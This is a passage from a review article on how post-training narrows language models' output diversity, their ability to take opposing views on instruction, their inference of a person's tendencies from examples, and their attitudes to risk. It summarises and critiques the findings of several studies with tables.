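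Results from one model family cannot prove that the number of teachers explains the difference in variety. The two lines also differ in their starting points, the content of their examples, whether those examples include reasoning, and the comparisons used for DPO. A proper test would compare two models whose training differs only in the number of teachers. The researchers acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model on almost any new material might also have produced Instruct's recovery.

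Even if the explanation is right, the data seems to have affected when variety disappeared more than how much remained, since Think and Instruct ended up at 38% and 34%. According to the paper's abstract, data composition determines the collapse, but the results support the more cautious wording elsewhere in the paper, that the two vary together.

### Contested questions and suppressed reasoning

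Think and Instruct both lost 78% of their semantic diversity on PRISM. The effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6 for both models. Think also lost 80% on one set of news summaries, so the drop isn't limited to questions about values. It matters more on PRISM because people can reasonably disagree about the answers.

The logical measure gives some reason to think that differences of stance survived. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, so Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's did not. This evidence is weak because the classifier pairs sentences by their order in each answer, the first with the first and the second with the second, and PRISM answers averaged more than 700 words across the models. Paired sentences may concern different points, and a contradiction between them doesn't necessarily mean that the answers reach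 different conclusions. Labelling the stance each answer takes would be a better test.

Karouzos's group also tested whether writing out the reasoning steered all 16 attempts to the same conclusion. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered immediately. Semantic diversity on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 in the base model. The group conclude that suppressing the reasoning recovers no diversity and that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

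Summarization was an exception. Without reasoning, semantic diversity rose on all three summary tasks, and on TL;DR, which uses Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But a judge model preferred Think's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time without reasoning, down from 38% with it, so much of the extra variety may have come from poor summaries. The experiment also tested only one inference-time change, so it cannot support the paper's broader claim that no such change is enough by itself.

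### How much of the lost variety was error

Base models make more mistakes than post-trained models, and there are usually more ways to be wrong than right, so some of the lost variety might be wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with answers that a program can check, measuring semantic diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. Training mainly removed mistakes if the fall in diversity disappears among correct answers, but if it remains, the model has lost valid alternatives.

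| Task | What the model must do | Share of the loss that was narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow checkable instructions, such as limits on format | 83% |
| Three mathematics sets | Solve problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP | Write short programs | 38% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | under 10% |

These shares are approximate. Dividing the paper's published average falls for the final Think model gives about 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP. By either calculation, the objection explains nearly all of the loss on HumanEval and little of it on IFEval. The difference makes sense because the base model wrote a lot of broken code, whereas many different answers can satisfy an instruction about format.

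A choice between two defensible treatments is more like IFEval in this respect, because neither option is an error. PRISM has no answer key, so the researchers could not make the same split there, and some of the base model's variety was probably bad writing. A judge model chose the final Think model's PRISM answers over the base model's in 94% of comparisons. Narrowing among correct answers also limits the gain from voting over repeated samples, as a later section explains.

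### Results from other models

In other studies of published checkpoints, post-training also reduced variety, but the biggest loss did not always come at the same stage. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety without embeddings. A separate base model processes a set of answers one after another, and if the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict, the set has little variety. The score also accounts for how plausible each answer is, so gibberish does not count as diverse. On OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, the score fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning.

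That agreement is useful because the method is so different, but the measure also has flaws. On the human-written test where it did best, it separated varied sets from repetitive ones with 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for an embedding measure. With one scoring model, it also gave a scrambled set of answers a higher diversity score than a coherent one.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways a text can continue at each step. On story writing, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. The stage that removes the most variety can therefore change with model size, even within one family.

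A test on a larger model again points to SFT. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name one member of a category, such as a tree, in a single word. Each checkpoint answered each of 96 prompts 20 times. The test counts choices directly, so differences in phrasing cannot affect the result. Parikh reports the entropy of the answers, and an entropy of H bits represents as much variety as 2^H equally common answers. The average entropies, converted to numbers of equally common answers, are as follows.

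| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

In all three models, the range of decision styles narrowed most during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Tülu 3, another model family with public checkpoints, hardly changed afterwards. But part of the drop in the table comes from the models learning to answer at all, so the loss of real alternatives is smaller than the drop shown.

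To get around this, Parikh measured the probability each checkpoint gave to each answer on a short list of popular ones. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not raise that percentage. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it did increase the most popular answer's share of the total probability given to the listed answers, from 44% to 58%, but this is a much milder change than a fall from 9.1 answers to 2.5.

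*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that, in two model families and at two sizes, a model's answers to one prompt already read like paraphrases of one another after SFT. It left open whether SFT creates this convergence or reveals preferences that the base model already had. Parikh's probabilities mostly support the second explanation, but SFT can also introduce a new favourite. When asked simply to pick a word, the 32-billion-parameter base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After SFT, "serendipity" was the most common choice, at 14%, but it fell to 2% by the end of reinforcement learning.

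### Similar answers from different models

The best-known study of finished models, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, sampling each model 50 times per request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word. Because the study compared finished models and not successive checkpoints, it cannot show which stage of training made them so similar.

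It is also hard to know how much similarity to expect. Jiang's group used random pairs of answers as a reference point, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs answered different requests, so they had little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. In Jiang's data, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect therefore survives the stricter comparison, since this is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

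This problem affects the Olmo 3 study less because it compares models on the same prompts, so a shared topic cannot explain why similarity rose after training. Part of the rise might still come from style. If post-training teaches a model to organise every answer the same way, the answers' embeddings may move closer together even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues could not determine how much style contributes to similarity among answers on the same topic.

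Counting ideas can also correct the impression that embeddings give. Jiang and colleagues originally described models' metaphors for time as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer's group had a language model label the metaphors in answers that Jiang's group had collected from 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%, and the rest was a long tail of rarer metaphors. The river was therefore more dominant than two clusters would suggest, but models still produced other metaphors.

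The river is also a very old human metaphor for time, so a study of narrowing needs human answers for comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* has none for the same requests. Parikh compared the pooled answers of up to 105 models with the first answers that US students gave in an earlier study when asked for examples of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students'. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories, though the procedures differed because the students went on to list more examples.

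Finished models also differ widely, even when they share a base. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 both descend from its V3 base model but were trained differently afterwards. In Parikh's test, v3-0324 gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. The gap between their scores for unusual answers shrank under greedy decoding, so the later training mostly widened the range of answers v3.2 samples from and had less effect on its first choices.

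## Taking another view when told to or shown examples

Users may be able to change a model's default answers by describing another view or showing examples of it. Intensive training toward one view can leave a model almost unable to pick the opposing answer on request, although a little more training restores the ability. Ordinary post-training seems to help models follow a described tendency, but it makes them worse at inferring one from examples, mainly by making them far too confident.

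### Training a model toward one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model to favour one view makes it worse at taking the opposite one. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Another is whether to defend your view or defer when you disagree with a team leader.

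The questions cover six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe differences between cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. Like medical attributes such as moral desert and protocol focus, each dimension has a high and a low end, and neither end is an error.

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward the high end and another toward the low end, which makes twelve runs. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. Training used 1,417 questions, and evaluation used the other 1,536, which included every question about work and family.

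To measure instructed steerability, the researchers put a principle in the prompt, such as giving priority to individual autonomy, and told the model to follow it without exception. They repeated the question with the opposite principle. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the requested answer the higher probability both times. This is stricter than the alignment accuracy used for triage decisions, because a model that ignores the instruction scores zero rather than 50%.

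Under SFT, the models' default changed before their steerability disappeared. Early in the first pass through the training data, they already chose the trained side on nearly all the evaluation questions. The next table shows the averages for Llama-3.1, including a test in which the model answered in its own words and a judge model rated its position from 1 to 7. In the no-instruction row, 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side. In the rows below it, 7 means the answer fully took the requested side.

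| Test | Before training | After 48 updates | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: follows both instructions | 88% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Free-form: no instruction | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.09 |
| Free-form: told to take the trained side | 6.28 | 6.53 | 6.59 |
| Free-form: told to take the opposing side | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.12 |

The loss also spread to work and family, topics left out of the training. Final steerability was about 1% on questions about those topics and 0.5% on new questions about the trained topics. The model had therefore learned to favour a value in general, not just particular answers. In the five dimensions where Llama-3.1 started with a clear leaning, steerability fell faster when the training opposed it.

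The models stayed much more steerable in free-form answers than in multiple choice. Shortly before the end of training, they picked the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever side the prompt requested. Yet when they wrote their own answers and the prompt requested the opposing side, their average score was 4.89, still on the requested side of the midpoint. GPT-4.1 mini also kept most of its free-form steerability until the last two checkpoints.

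How much the loss matters therefore depends on how the model is used. A triage system that chooses from a fixed list of treatments is more like the multiple-choice test, while an adviser that explains a point of view is more like the free-form test.

The way the researchers scored the multiple-choice answers might explain part of the gap. They trained the open models on whole answer sentences but tested them on the letters A and B. By the end of SFT, three of the twelve Llama models gave almost no probability to either letter, so which letter they favored means little. But steerability was at most 0.9% even in the six models that still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability, so the near-total loss under SFT is real for this kind of question.

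### Longer training and a weaker KL penalty

The DPO experiments show most clearly that a model can develop a narrow default without losing steerability. The paper uses β for the inverse of the KL weight, so its β settings from 0.5 to 20 are KL weights from 2 down to 0.05. At every weight, GPT-4.1 mini learned to choose the trained side by default almost every time. Its steerability stayed above 80% with a weight of 2 but fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05. A developer who looked only at default answers could not have told these models apart. Slocum and colleagues describe weights between 0.01 and 0.1 as typical, a range that includes the harmful setting.

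The RLHF results are harder to interpret. As the KL weight fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% to 90%. Multiple-choice steerability declined during training at every weight, and faster at lower weights. In free-form answers, however, steerability declined with longer training but did not track the KL weight. After 48 updates, every run still scored close to 6 out of 7 for following instructions. By the end, scores were between 4.3 and 5.5, and a run with a KL weight of 0.1 scored lower (4.31) than one with a weight of 0.001 (5.38).

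Some of these models often failed to give a valid answer. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the judge rejected 31% of the free-form answers as malformed, and the letters A and B together got only 13% of the probability in the multiple-choice test. But the judge rejected a similar share at a weight of 0.001, so malformed answers cannot explain why the model with the stronger penalty followed instructions less well. Longer training reduced steerability on both tests, while a stronger penalty helped only on the multiple-choice test.

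Dierking and colleagues also repeated the RLHF runs with disagreement in the preference data, reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, 93% of default answers were on the trained side when 25% of the preferences were reversed, compared with 92% when the data was unanimous and 70% when 45% were reversed.

After training on the 75/25 data, the reward models scored the majority's side higher on most questions, including questions on new topics. Each question had only one label, so the reward model could fit the reversed labels as exceptions to a general rule. This is another way a majority can become nearly unanimous, and it happens before the KL weight has any effect.

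### Whether the model can't or won't

When a model doesn't take the opposing view on request, it may be unable to identify which answer fits that view, or it may be able to but still give the other answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they showed the model a principle, a question and two answers, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They told the model that they weren't asking for its own preference. They counted a question as recognised only if the model picked the right answer for each of the two opposing principles.

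Recognition fell along with steerability. In Llama-3.1, recognition was 76% before SFT and 11% afterwards, while steerability after SFT was 0.9%. The final models therefore failed both tests on at least 88% of the questions. On another 10% to 11%, they recognised both answers but did not follow both instructions. The researchers conclude that "won't" failures account for only a small share of the loss.

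The test is less decisive than it seems from these numbers, because a model can follow an instruction without passing the test. Before SFT, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of the questions but recognised the matching answers on only 76%, so on at least 12% of the questions it followed both instructions without recognising the matching answers.

The gap was wider in a second experiment, which used questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The opposing sides were the majority positions of two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model recognised which answer belonged to which group on 13% of the questions, yet it could take both sides on 46%. After SFT toward one group, recognition rose to 33% while steerability fell to 31%. This suggests that losing recognition is not the main reason for losing steerability.

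A model can also fail the recognition test out of habit. The recognition prompt looks much like the training prompts, with a question followed by two possible actions. A model that has learned to choose the trained side in such pairs could fail even if it still knew which answer matched which principle. The free-form results support this explanation, because a model needs some knowledge of what individualism recommends in a new situation to argue for it there. "Can't" fairly describes the models' behaviour on the test, but it overstates how much knowledge they had lost.

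### Erased or inaccessible

If the knowledge is still there, a small amount of training should make it usable again. Dierking and colleagues took the final SFT versions of Llama-3.1 and trained them only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both ends of the dimension. None of the new prompts asked the model to adopt a view. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on the evaluation questions after a small number of updates, and finished at 94% and 95%. The models still chose the originally trained side in 90% of their default answers.

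Steerability also recovered on work and family questions, to 94% and 93% respectively. On free-form answers, the average score for following instructions rose to 6.63, above the model's 6.28 before any of this training. In the survey experiment, steerability reached 66% on political questions and 78% on religious ones, both higher than at the start.

Results varied across runs. Steerability was at least 77% in every run, but one run lost its trained default, choosing the trained side only 35% of the time. The training also damaged some models' ability to answer. The judge accepted 87% of free-form answers on average, but only 21% in the worst run. Seven of the twelve models put less than 20% of their probability on the letters A and B, but average steerability was also 95% among the five models that still put at least half on them.

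Researchers use the term *spurious forgetting* for cases where knowledge disappears from a model's answers but remains stored in the model. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) tests for this by briefly retraining a model on half of the data from a task it seems to have forgotten, then testing it on the other half. The score on that other half should be close to 100% if the knowledge survived and close to zero if it is gone. The test works well for arbitrary facts, such as the birthplaces of invented people. One person's birthplace gives no clue to another's, so a model that recalls facts from the half it wasn't retrained on must have kept them.

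This test is less conclusive for values. Telling which of two actions is more individualist is a general skill, so a model could relearn it from the training questions and apply it to new ones. High scores on the work and family questions therefore don't prove that the model had kept the skill. The speed of the recovery is better evidence, as are the free-form answers, which still leaned toward the requested side before recognition training began.

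Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how stored knowledge can become inaccessible. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. They then trained it only on facts about new people, with answers that overlapped with group B's. The model's recall of group A's facts collapsed. As training continued, that recall partly returned without the model seeing group A again, then slowly declined.

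The collapse happens because the model's internal representations of different facts share a component. When all the new answers lie in one region of the possible outputs, training pushes every representation toward that region. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model's output now favours the new answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared. They attribute the slow decline instead to changes to individual facts, which accumulate and do lasting damage.

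One-sided training on values also pushes many answers in the same direction, so a common shift could explain why such a large loss was so easy to reverse. This remains a conjecture, because Palit's group studied recall of facts, and Dierking's group measured only their models' answers, not the representations behind them. The slow decline would also be a reason to worry about long training runs, since brief retraining might not reverse that part of the loss.

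A simpler explanation for the recovery is that recognition training was almost the same as steering practice, so learning one task taught the model most of what it needed for the other. Both prompts contain a principle, a question and two actions, and both include an instruction to choose the action that best fits the principle. The steering prompt adds that the model should do this whatever it would otherwise prefer.

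The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from this similarity, and they do not claim that losing recognition causes a model to lose steerability. The recovery on the free-form prompt is more persuasive because that prompt offers no options and tells the model not to restate the principle. A stronger test would train recognition on one value and measure steerability on another.

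Whatever the explanation, a developer can restore most of a model's ability to take the opposing view without giving up the default that the earlier training produced. Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the default itself through stance-distribution matching, which a later section describes.

### How far the result applies to ordinary post-training

The SFT runs were deliberately artificial. Every example in a run favoured the same side of one value, and none rewarded the model for taking the other side on request. Ordinary post-training combines many aims and includes training in following instructions, which can improve steerability even while the default narrows. The experiments show what can happen without that training, but they don't estimate how much steerability a typical assistant has lost. Each configuration was trained only once, so the results don't show how much the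 figures would vary between runs.

The models were highly steerable before the one-sided training began, including GPT-4.1 mini, which had already gone through OpenAI's post-training. The triage results of Ravichandran and colleagues were weaker but point the same way.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) directly compared base and post-trained models on a much simpler task. They told each model how often a biased coin landed on heads, then measured the probability it gave to heads on the next flip. The base models mostly ignored the description, giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. The post-trained models also leaned toward heads but followed the description better, especially when told that the coin always or never landed on heads.

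Stating a percentage for a coin is very different from having a decision style, but the result makes sense. A base model has had no special training to follow a description, so it can be hard to steer in words. Post-training can therefore widen the range that a user can reach through instructions. The next section covers instructed attitudes to risk, which are a test closer to real decisions.

Too much ordinary instruction fine-tuning may still make a model less responsive to its prompt. Dierking and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues on prompts that contradicted facts the models had memorised. During instruction fine-tuning, the models' reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell. That study concerned facts rather than values.

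### Inferring a person's tendencies from examples

Examples are a harder way to convey a perspective than instructions, because the model has to infer the pattern from them. Sorensen and colleagues tested this ability, called few-shot steerability, with Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks. In many of the tasks, the prompt contains several questions with one person's answers, and the model has to predict that person's answer to the next question. Other tasks involve draws from an unknown distribution.

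The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats with each post-trained model and reported the best result, so an awkward format is unlikely to explain a poor score. They then ran the same comparison on eight tests of general capabilities, such as school knowledge and reading comprehension, where examples only show the model what kind of answer to give.

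| Change in accuracy after post-training | Steerability tasks | General capability tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse | 35 | 2 |
| No significant change | 33 | 13 |
| Significantly better | 7 | 8 |
| Total stated in the paper | 76 | 24 |

Post-training often made models worse at learning about a particular person or distribution from examples, while their use of examples on ordinary tasks mostly stayed the same or improved. This contrast is clear even though the published counts in both columns are one short of the stated total. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches.

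Accuracy records only whether the model's most likely answer was correct. Sorensen and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the person's real answer using the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Lower is better, and confident mistakes increase the loss greatly. By this measure, the damage was more widespread. Loss increased in all 50 multiple-choice comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it increased in 11, decreased in 3 and did not change significantly in 11.

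Results on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, show how different the two measures can be. The models saw up to 21 of a person's answers before predicting the next one. The table also gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model was and how often it was right (zero is perfect).

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | Loss, base → post-trained | Calibration error, base → post-trained |
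|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 | 0.015 → 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 | 0.020 → 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 | 0.012 → 0.024 |

Gemma's best guess was right almost as often after post-training as before. But with natural logarithms, a loss of 1.50 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 22% for the person's real answer, and a loss of 4.10 to only 1.7%.

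This can happen with no change in accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models choose among four answers and each is right 40% of the time. The first always assigns 40% probability to its top answer and 20% to each of the others, for an average loss of 1.33. The second assigns 99% to its top answer and splits the remaining 1% equally, for an average loss of 3.43. The second model's loss is higher because it is overconfident, and whenever it is wrong it has given the right answer a probability of only about 0.3%.

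A drop of one or two percentage points is small if a triage system only needs the choice a particular medic would most likely make. But overconfidence is a serious problem if the system should ask the medic when it is unsure, or if someone wants to sample the range of choices the medic might make. Few-shot steerability can therefore look nearly intact or badly damaged, depending on the measure.

The pattern holds across the five multiple-choice datasets that Sorensen and colleagues reserved for testing. They report averages relative to models trained with their own method, Spectrum Tuning, which a later section covers. Relative accuracy was 0.99 for the base models and 0.98 for the post-trained ones, while relative loss was 1.19 for the base models and 2.62 for the post-trained ones.

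Llama's small increase in loss suggests that severe overconfidence is not inevitable. The three developers used different post-training, but the study compared only the base and final models, so it cannot show which stage or data caused the difference. It also covered only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. It scored each answer directly, so it did not test whether a model would do better if it first wrote out what the examples revealed about the person.

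### How a strong prior can outweigh examples

One possible explanation, which Sorensen and colleagues offer as an untested hypothesis, is that post-training gives models strong prior expectations that examples cannot easily override. Suppose a model has to predict whether a medic will make a bold or a cautious choice. The model's initial expectation can take the form of a Beta(a, b) distribution, which works as though the model had already seen a bold choices and b cautious ones. After k bold choices in n real decisions, the predicted probability that the next choice will be bold is

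(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Now suppose the prompt shows eight decisions by this medic, all of them bold. The table gives the prediction under three different priors.

| Prior | Prediction before any examples | Prediction after eight bold choices |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 50% | 10/12 = 83% |
| Beta(2, 98) | 2% | 10/108 = 9% |
| Beta(0.08, 3.92) | 2% | 8.08/12 = 67% |

With a Beta(2, 98) prior, the model still predicts caution after eight bold choices in a row, and it would need 96 to reach even odds. A low starting prediction alone does not cause this. The Beta(0.08, 3.92) prior also starts at 2%, but its prediction changes quickly because it has the weight of only four earlier decisions. It would suit a population in which most medics are consistently cautious and a few are consistently bold, so that a handful of decisions is enough to tell which kind a medic is.

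Researchers therefore cannot tell from a model's default answers how easily examples will change its predictions. To measure the strength of a prior, they have to add examples one at a time and track how quickly the model's predictions change.

Gupta and colleagues listed earlier coin flips in the prompt and compared each model's next prediction with the formula's. The models broadly updated as the formula requires, and most of their errors came from poor priors, such as a bias toward heads, which fits the idea that the prior is the weak point. The results only partly support the hypothesis, though, because base models showed the same pattern and post-trained models did not generally take longer to move away from their priors.

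To fit the models' behaviour, the researchers had to let old evidence fade by multiplying a and b by a number γ between 0 and 1 before each new flip. A lower γ means a shorter memory. The best-fitting γ fell from 0.88 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.47 in the post-trained version, and from 0.49 to 0.31 in Gemma 2 2B. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.69 to 0.91. So in two of the three pairs, post-training made earlier expectations fade faster, whereas a strong prior would make them persist.

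A short memory can also distort a model's estimate of a person's style. Suppose a medic makes six bold choices followed by two cautious ones, and the model starts from Beta(2, 2). With no fading, the formula gives a 67% probability that the next choice will be bold. The probability is 62% with the base Llama's γ but only 22% with the post-trained Llama's γ, which gives the first six choices almost no weight. Such a model responds readily to examples but is poor at inferring a stable tendency from them.

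The coin results may not carry over to decisions about people. Gupta and colleagues estimated γ from sequences in which the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through, so discounting earlier flips was partly correct. Post-training also gives a model little reason to favour heads, but it may teach the model a great deal about how a responsible medic should choose. A model could therefore update quickly on coin flips but slowly on evidence that a medic is bold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that post-training relies too heavily on tasks with a single correct answer. A model trained this way might treat each survey question as having a right answer and give that answer nearly all the probability, whatever the person had said before.

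## Attitudes to risk before and after post-training

Researchers have measured attitude to risk more thoroughly than any other decision style, because economists and psychologists already had standard tests for it. A *risk-averse* person would accept a sure amount smaller than a gamble's average payoff instead of the gamble. A *risk-neutral* person cares only about the average, and a *risk-seeking* person would turn down a sure amount larger than the average to gamble.

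In two studies of small models, post-training mostly made the default attitude to risk more cautious, while the range of attitudes a model could adopt on instruction grew in some versions and shrank in others. The studies' conclusions differ more than their results do. According to one, post-training leaves a model cautious even when it is told to be bold, while according to the other, instruction-tuned models are easier to push toward either caution or boldness.

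### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on sample conversations with an AI assistant. They had about 60 questions and answers for each of three values: harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They trained one version on each value and a fourth on all three, and held back some examples for testing.

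They then told each version that it had $10 and asked how much it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. They asked 100 times, then repeated the test with a prompt that began "You are a risk-loving agent" or "You are a risk-averse agent". The table gives the average stakes.

| Version | No instruction | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-averse | Gap between instructions |
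|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $6.98 | $6.16 | $5.52 | $0.64 |
| Harmless | $5.00 | $5.20 | $0.37 | $4.83 |
| Helpful | $4.98 | $5.31 | $1.82 | $3.49 |
| Honest | $4.62 | $4.96 | $1.94 | $3.02 |
| Combined | $1.82 | $0.99 | $0.65 | $0.34 |

The models' descriptions of themselves moved in the same direction. The starting model called itself risk-loving in 81% of the answers in which it stated a preference, and the combined version called itself risk-averse in 98%. The paper's introduction describes the starting model as mostly risk-neutral, but the paper's own table of answers and the $6.98 stake both contradict this. The versions trained only on harmlessness or only on helpfulness almost always called themselves risk-neutral, so neither value alone made the model describe itself as cautious.

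The stakes are harder to interpret. Because the bet's average gain is zero, a risk-averse person should stake nothing, a risk-seeking person should stake everything, and a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer any amount. A stake of $5, which the harmless version chose every time, may just be a convenient middle answer.

With $500 to stake, the starting model and the harmless version staked similar amounts on average, $265 and $247, but the standard deviation fell from $184 to $24. At that amount, training on a single value mainly made the model stake close to half the money more consistently, and did not make it significantly more cautious. Some of the fall in variety may be artificial, because the researchers replaced refusals with the model's average answer.

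Ouyang and colleagues conclude from the stakes the models chose under instruction that this training creates a lasting aversion to risk that instructions cannot easily override. The combined version fits that description, but the starting model hardly followed the instructions either. Its gap of $0.64 could be chance, given how much its answers varied. The three single-value versions responded far more strongly, becoming very cautious on request, but none staked much more than half of the $10 when told to be bold.

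Results with more money were erratic. With $500, the helpful version staked $476 under the bold instruction and $72 under the cautious one, while the harmless version staked $237 and $223. The combined version had a smaller gap between its bold and cautious stakes than the starting model at all three amounts tested ($10, $100 and $500).

The combined version also had about three times as much training data as each of the others, so the cause could be the amount of training rather than the mixture of values. Dierking and colleagues (see the previous section) found that longer training toward one side of a value reduced steerability. Training a version on an equally large set of harmlessness examples would help separate the two explanations.

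Two further tests used more realistic financial decisions. When dividing money between a US share fund and government bonds, the starting model put 50% in shares and the combined version put in 35%. When the prompt included average returns from recessions, these figures fell to 43% and 4%, respectively. The second result may partly reflect a sensible response to poor returns.

In the other test, the models predicted companies' capital spending from transcripts of earnings calls. The combined version scored most transcripts zero, meaning "no change" or "no information". The paper treats this as excessive caution, but a model that defaulted to one answer would get the same scores.

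### Bold and cautious prompts

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) used a 13-item questionnaire from personal finance to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In one item, a game-show contestant chooses between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. These answers score from 1 to 4, in that order. A total of 18 or less counts as low risk tolerance, and 33 or more as high.

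The researchers gave each model neutral, bold and cautious prompts, with five wordings of each, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

| Model | Neutral | Bold | Cautious | Gap between bold and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
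| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 9.9 |

Both instruct models were slightly more cautious by default than their base models. When instructed to take different attitudes to risk, they also covered a much wider range than the base models did, extending further toward both caution and risk-taking. The theory of preference training allows this combination, but the study compared only finished models, so it cannot show which stage of training produced it.

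The mathematics and reasoning variants had narrow gaps, so specialised training does not necessarily bring the same benefit. But the test may have been unfair to the reasoning model, because it limited every model's answer to 50 tokens, far too few for a model trained to reason at length first. The researchers also used a chat format for the two instruct models and a plain-text prompt with sample answers for the reasoning model. A model that doesn't understand the task and answers at random would score about the same under every prompt, so a narrow gap can result from random answers as well as from a fixed attitude to risk.

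A wide gap does not always mean that a model represents a style faithfully, either. Under the cautious prompts, the instruct version of Llama scored close to the minimum of 13 because it chose the safest answer to nearly every question. Those prompts described people such as a retiree who could not afford any losses, and the bold ones included a trader "completely unfazed by volatility or total loss". Such descriptions nearly determine the answers, so the results show that a model can reach the extremes, but not that it can represent someone only a little more careful than average.

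A high score on the questionnaire can also reflect a calculation of expected value rather than a taste for risk. The four options in the game-show question are worth $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000 on average, so a risk-neutral contestant would choose the 5% chance and get the highest score for risk-taking.

### What the models' lottery choices add

For a finer measure, Wang and colleagues generated thousands of choices between two lotteries. In one example, option A pays $100 or $200 with equal probability, while option B pays $120 with 60% probability and $140 otherwise. A pays more on average ($150 versus $128), but B's payoff varies less.

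The researchers then looked for a *utility function*, u(x), that could explain each model's choices by assigning a value to every amount of money x. A lottery's expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by probability:

U = Σ p(x) u(x)

The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(U(A) − U(B)))]

where k measures how reliably the model picks the option with the higher utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the function describes risk aversion. A common example is *constant relative risk aversion*:

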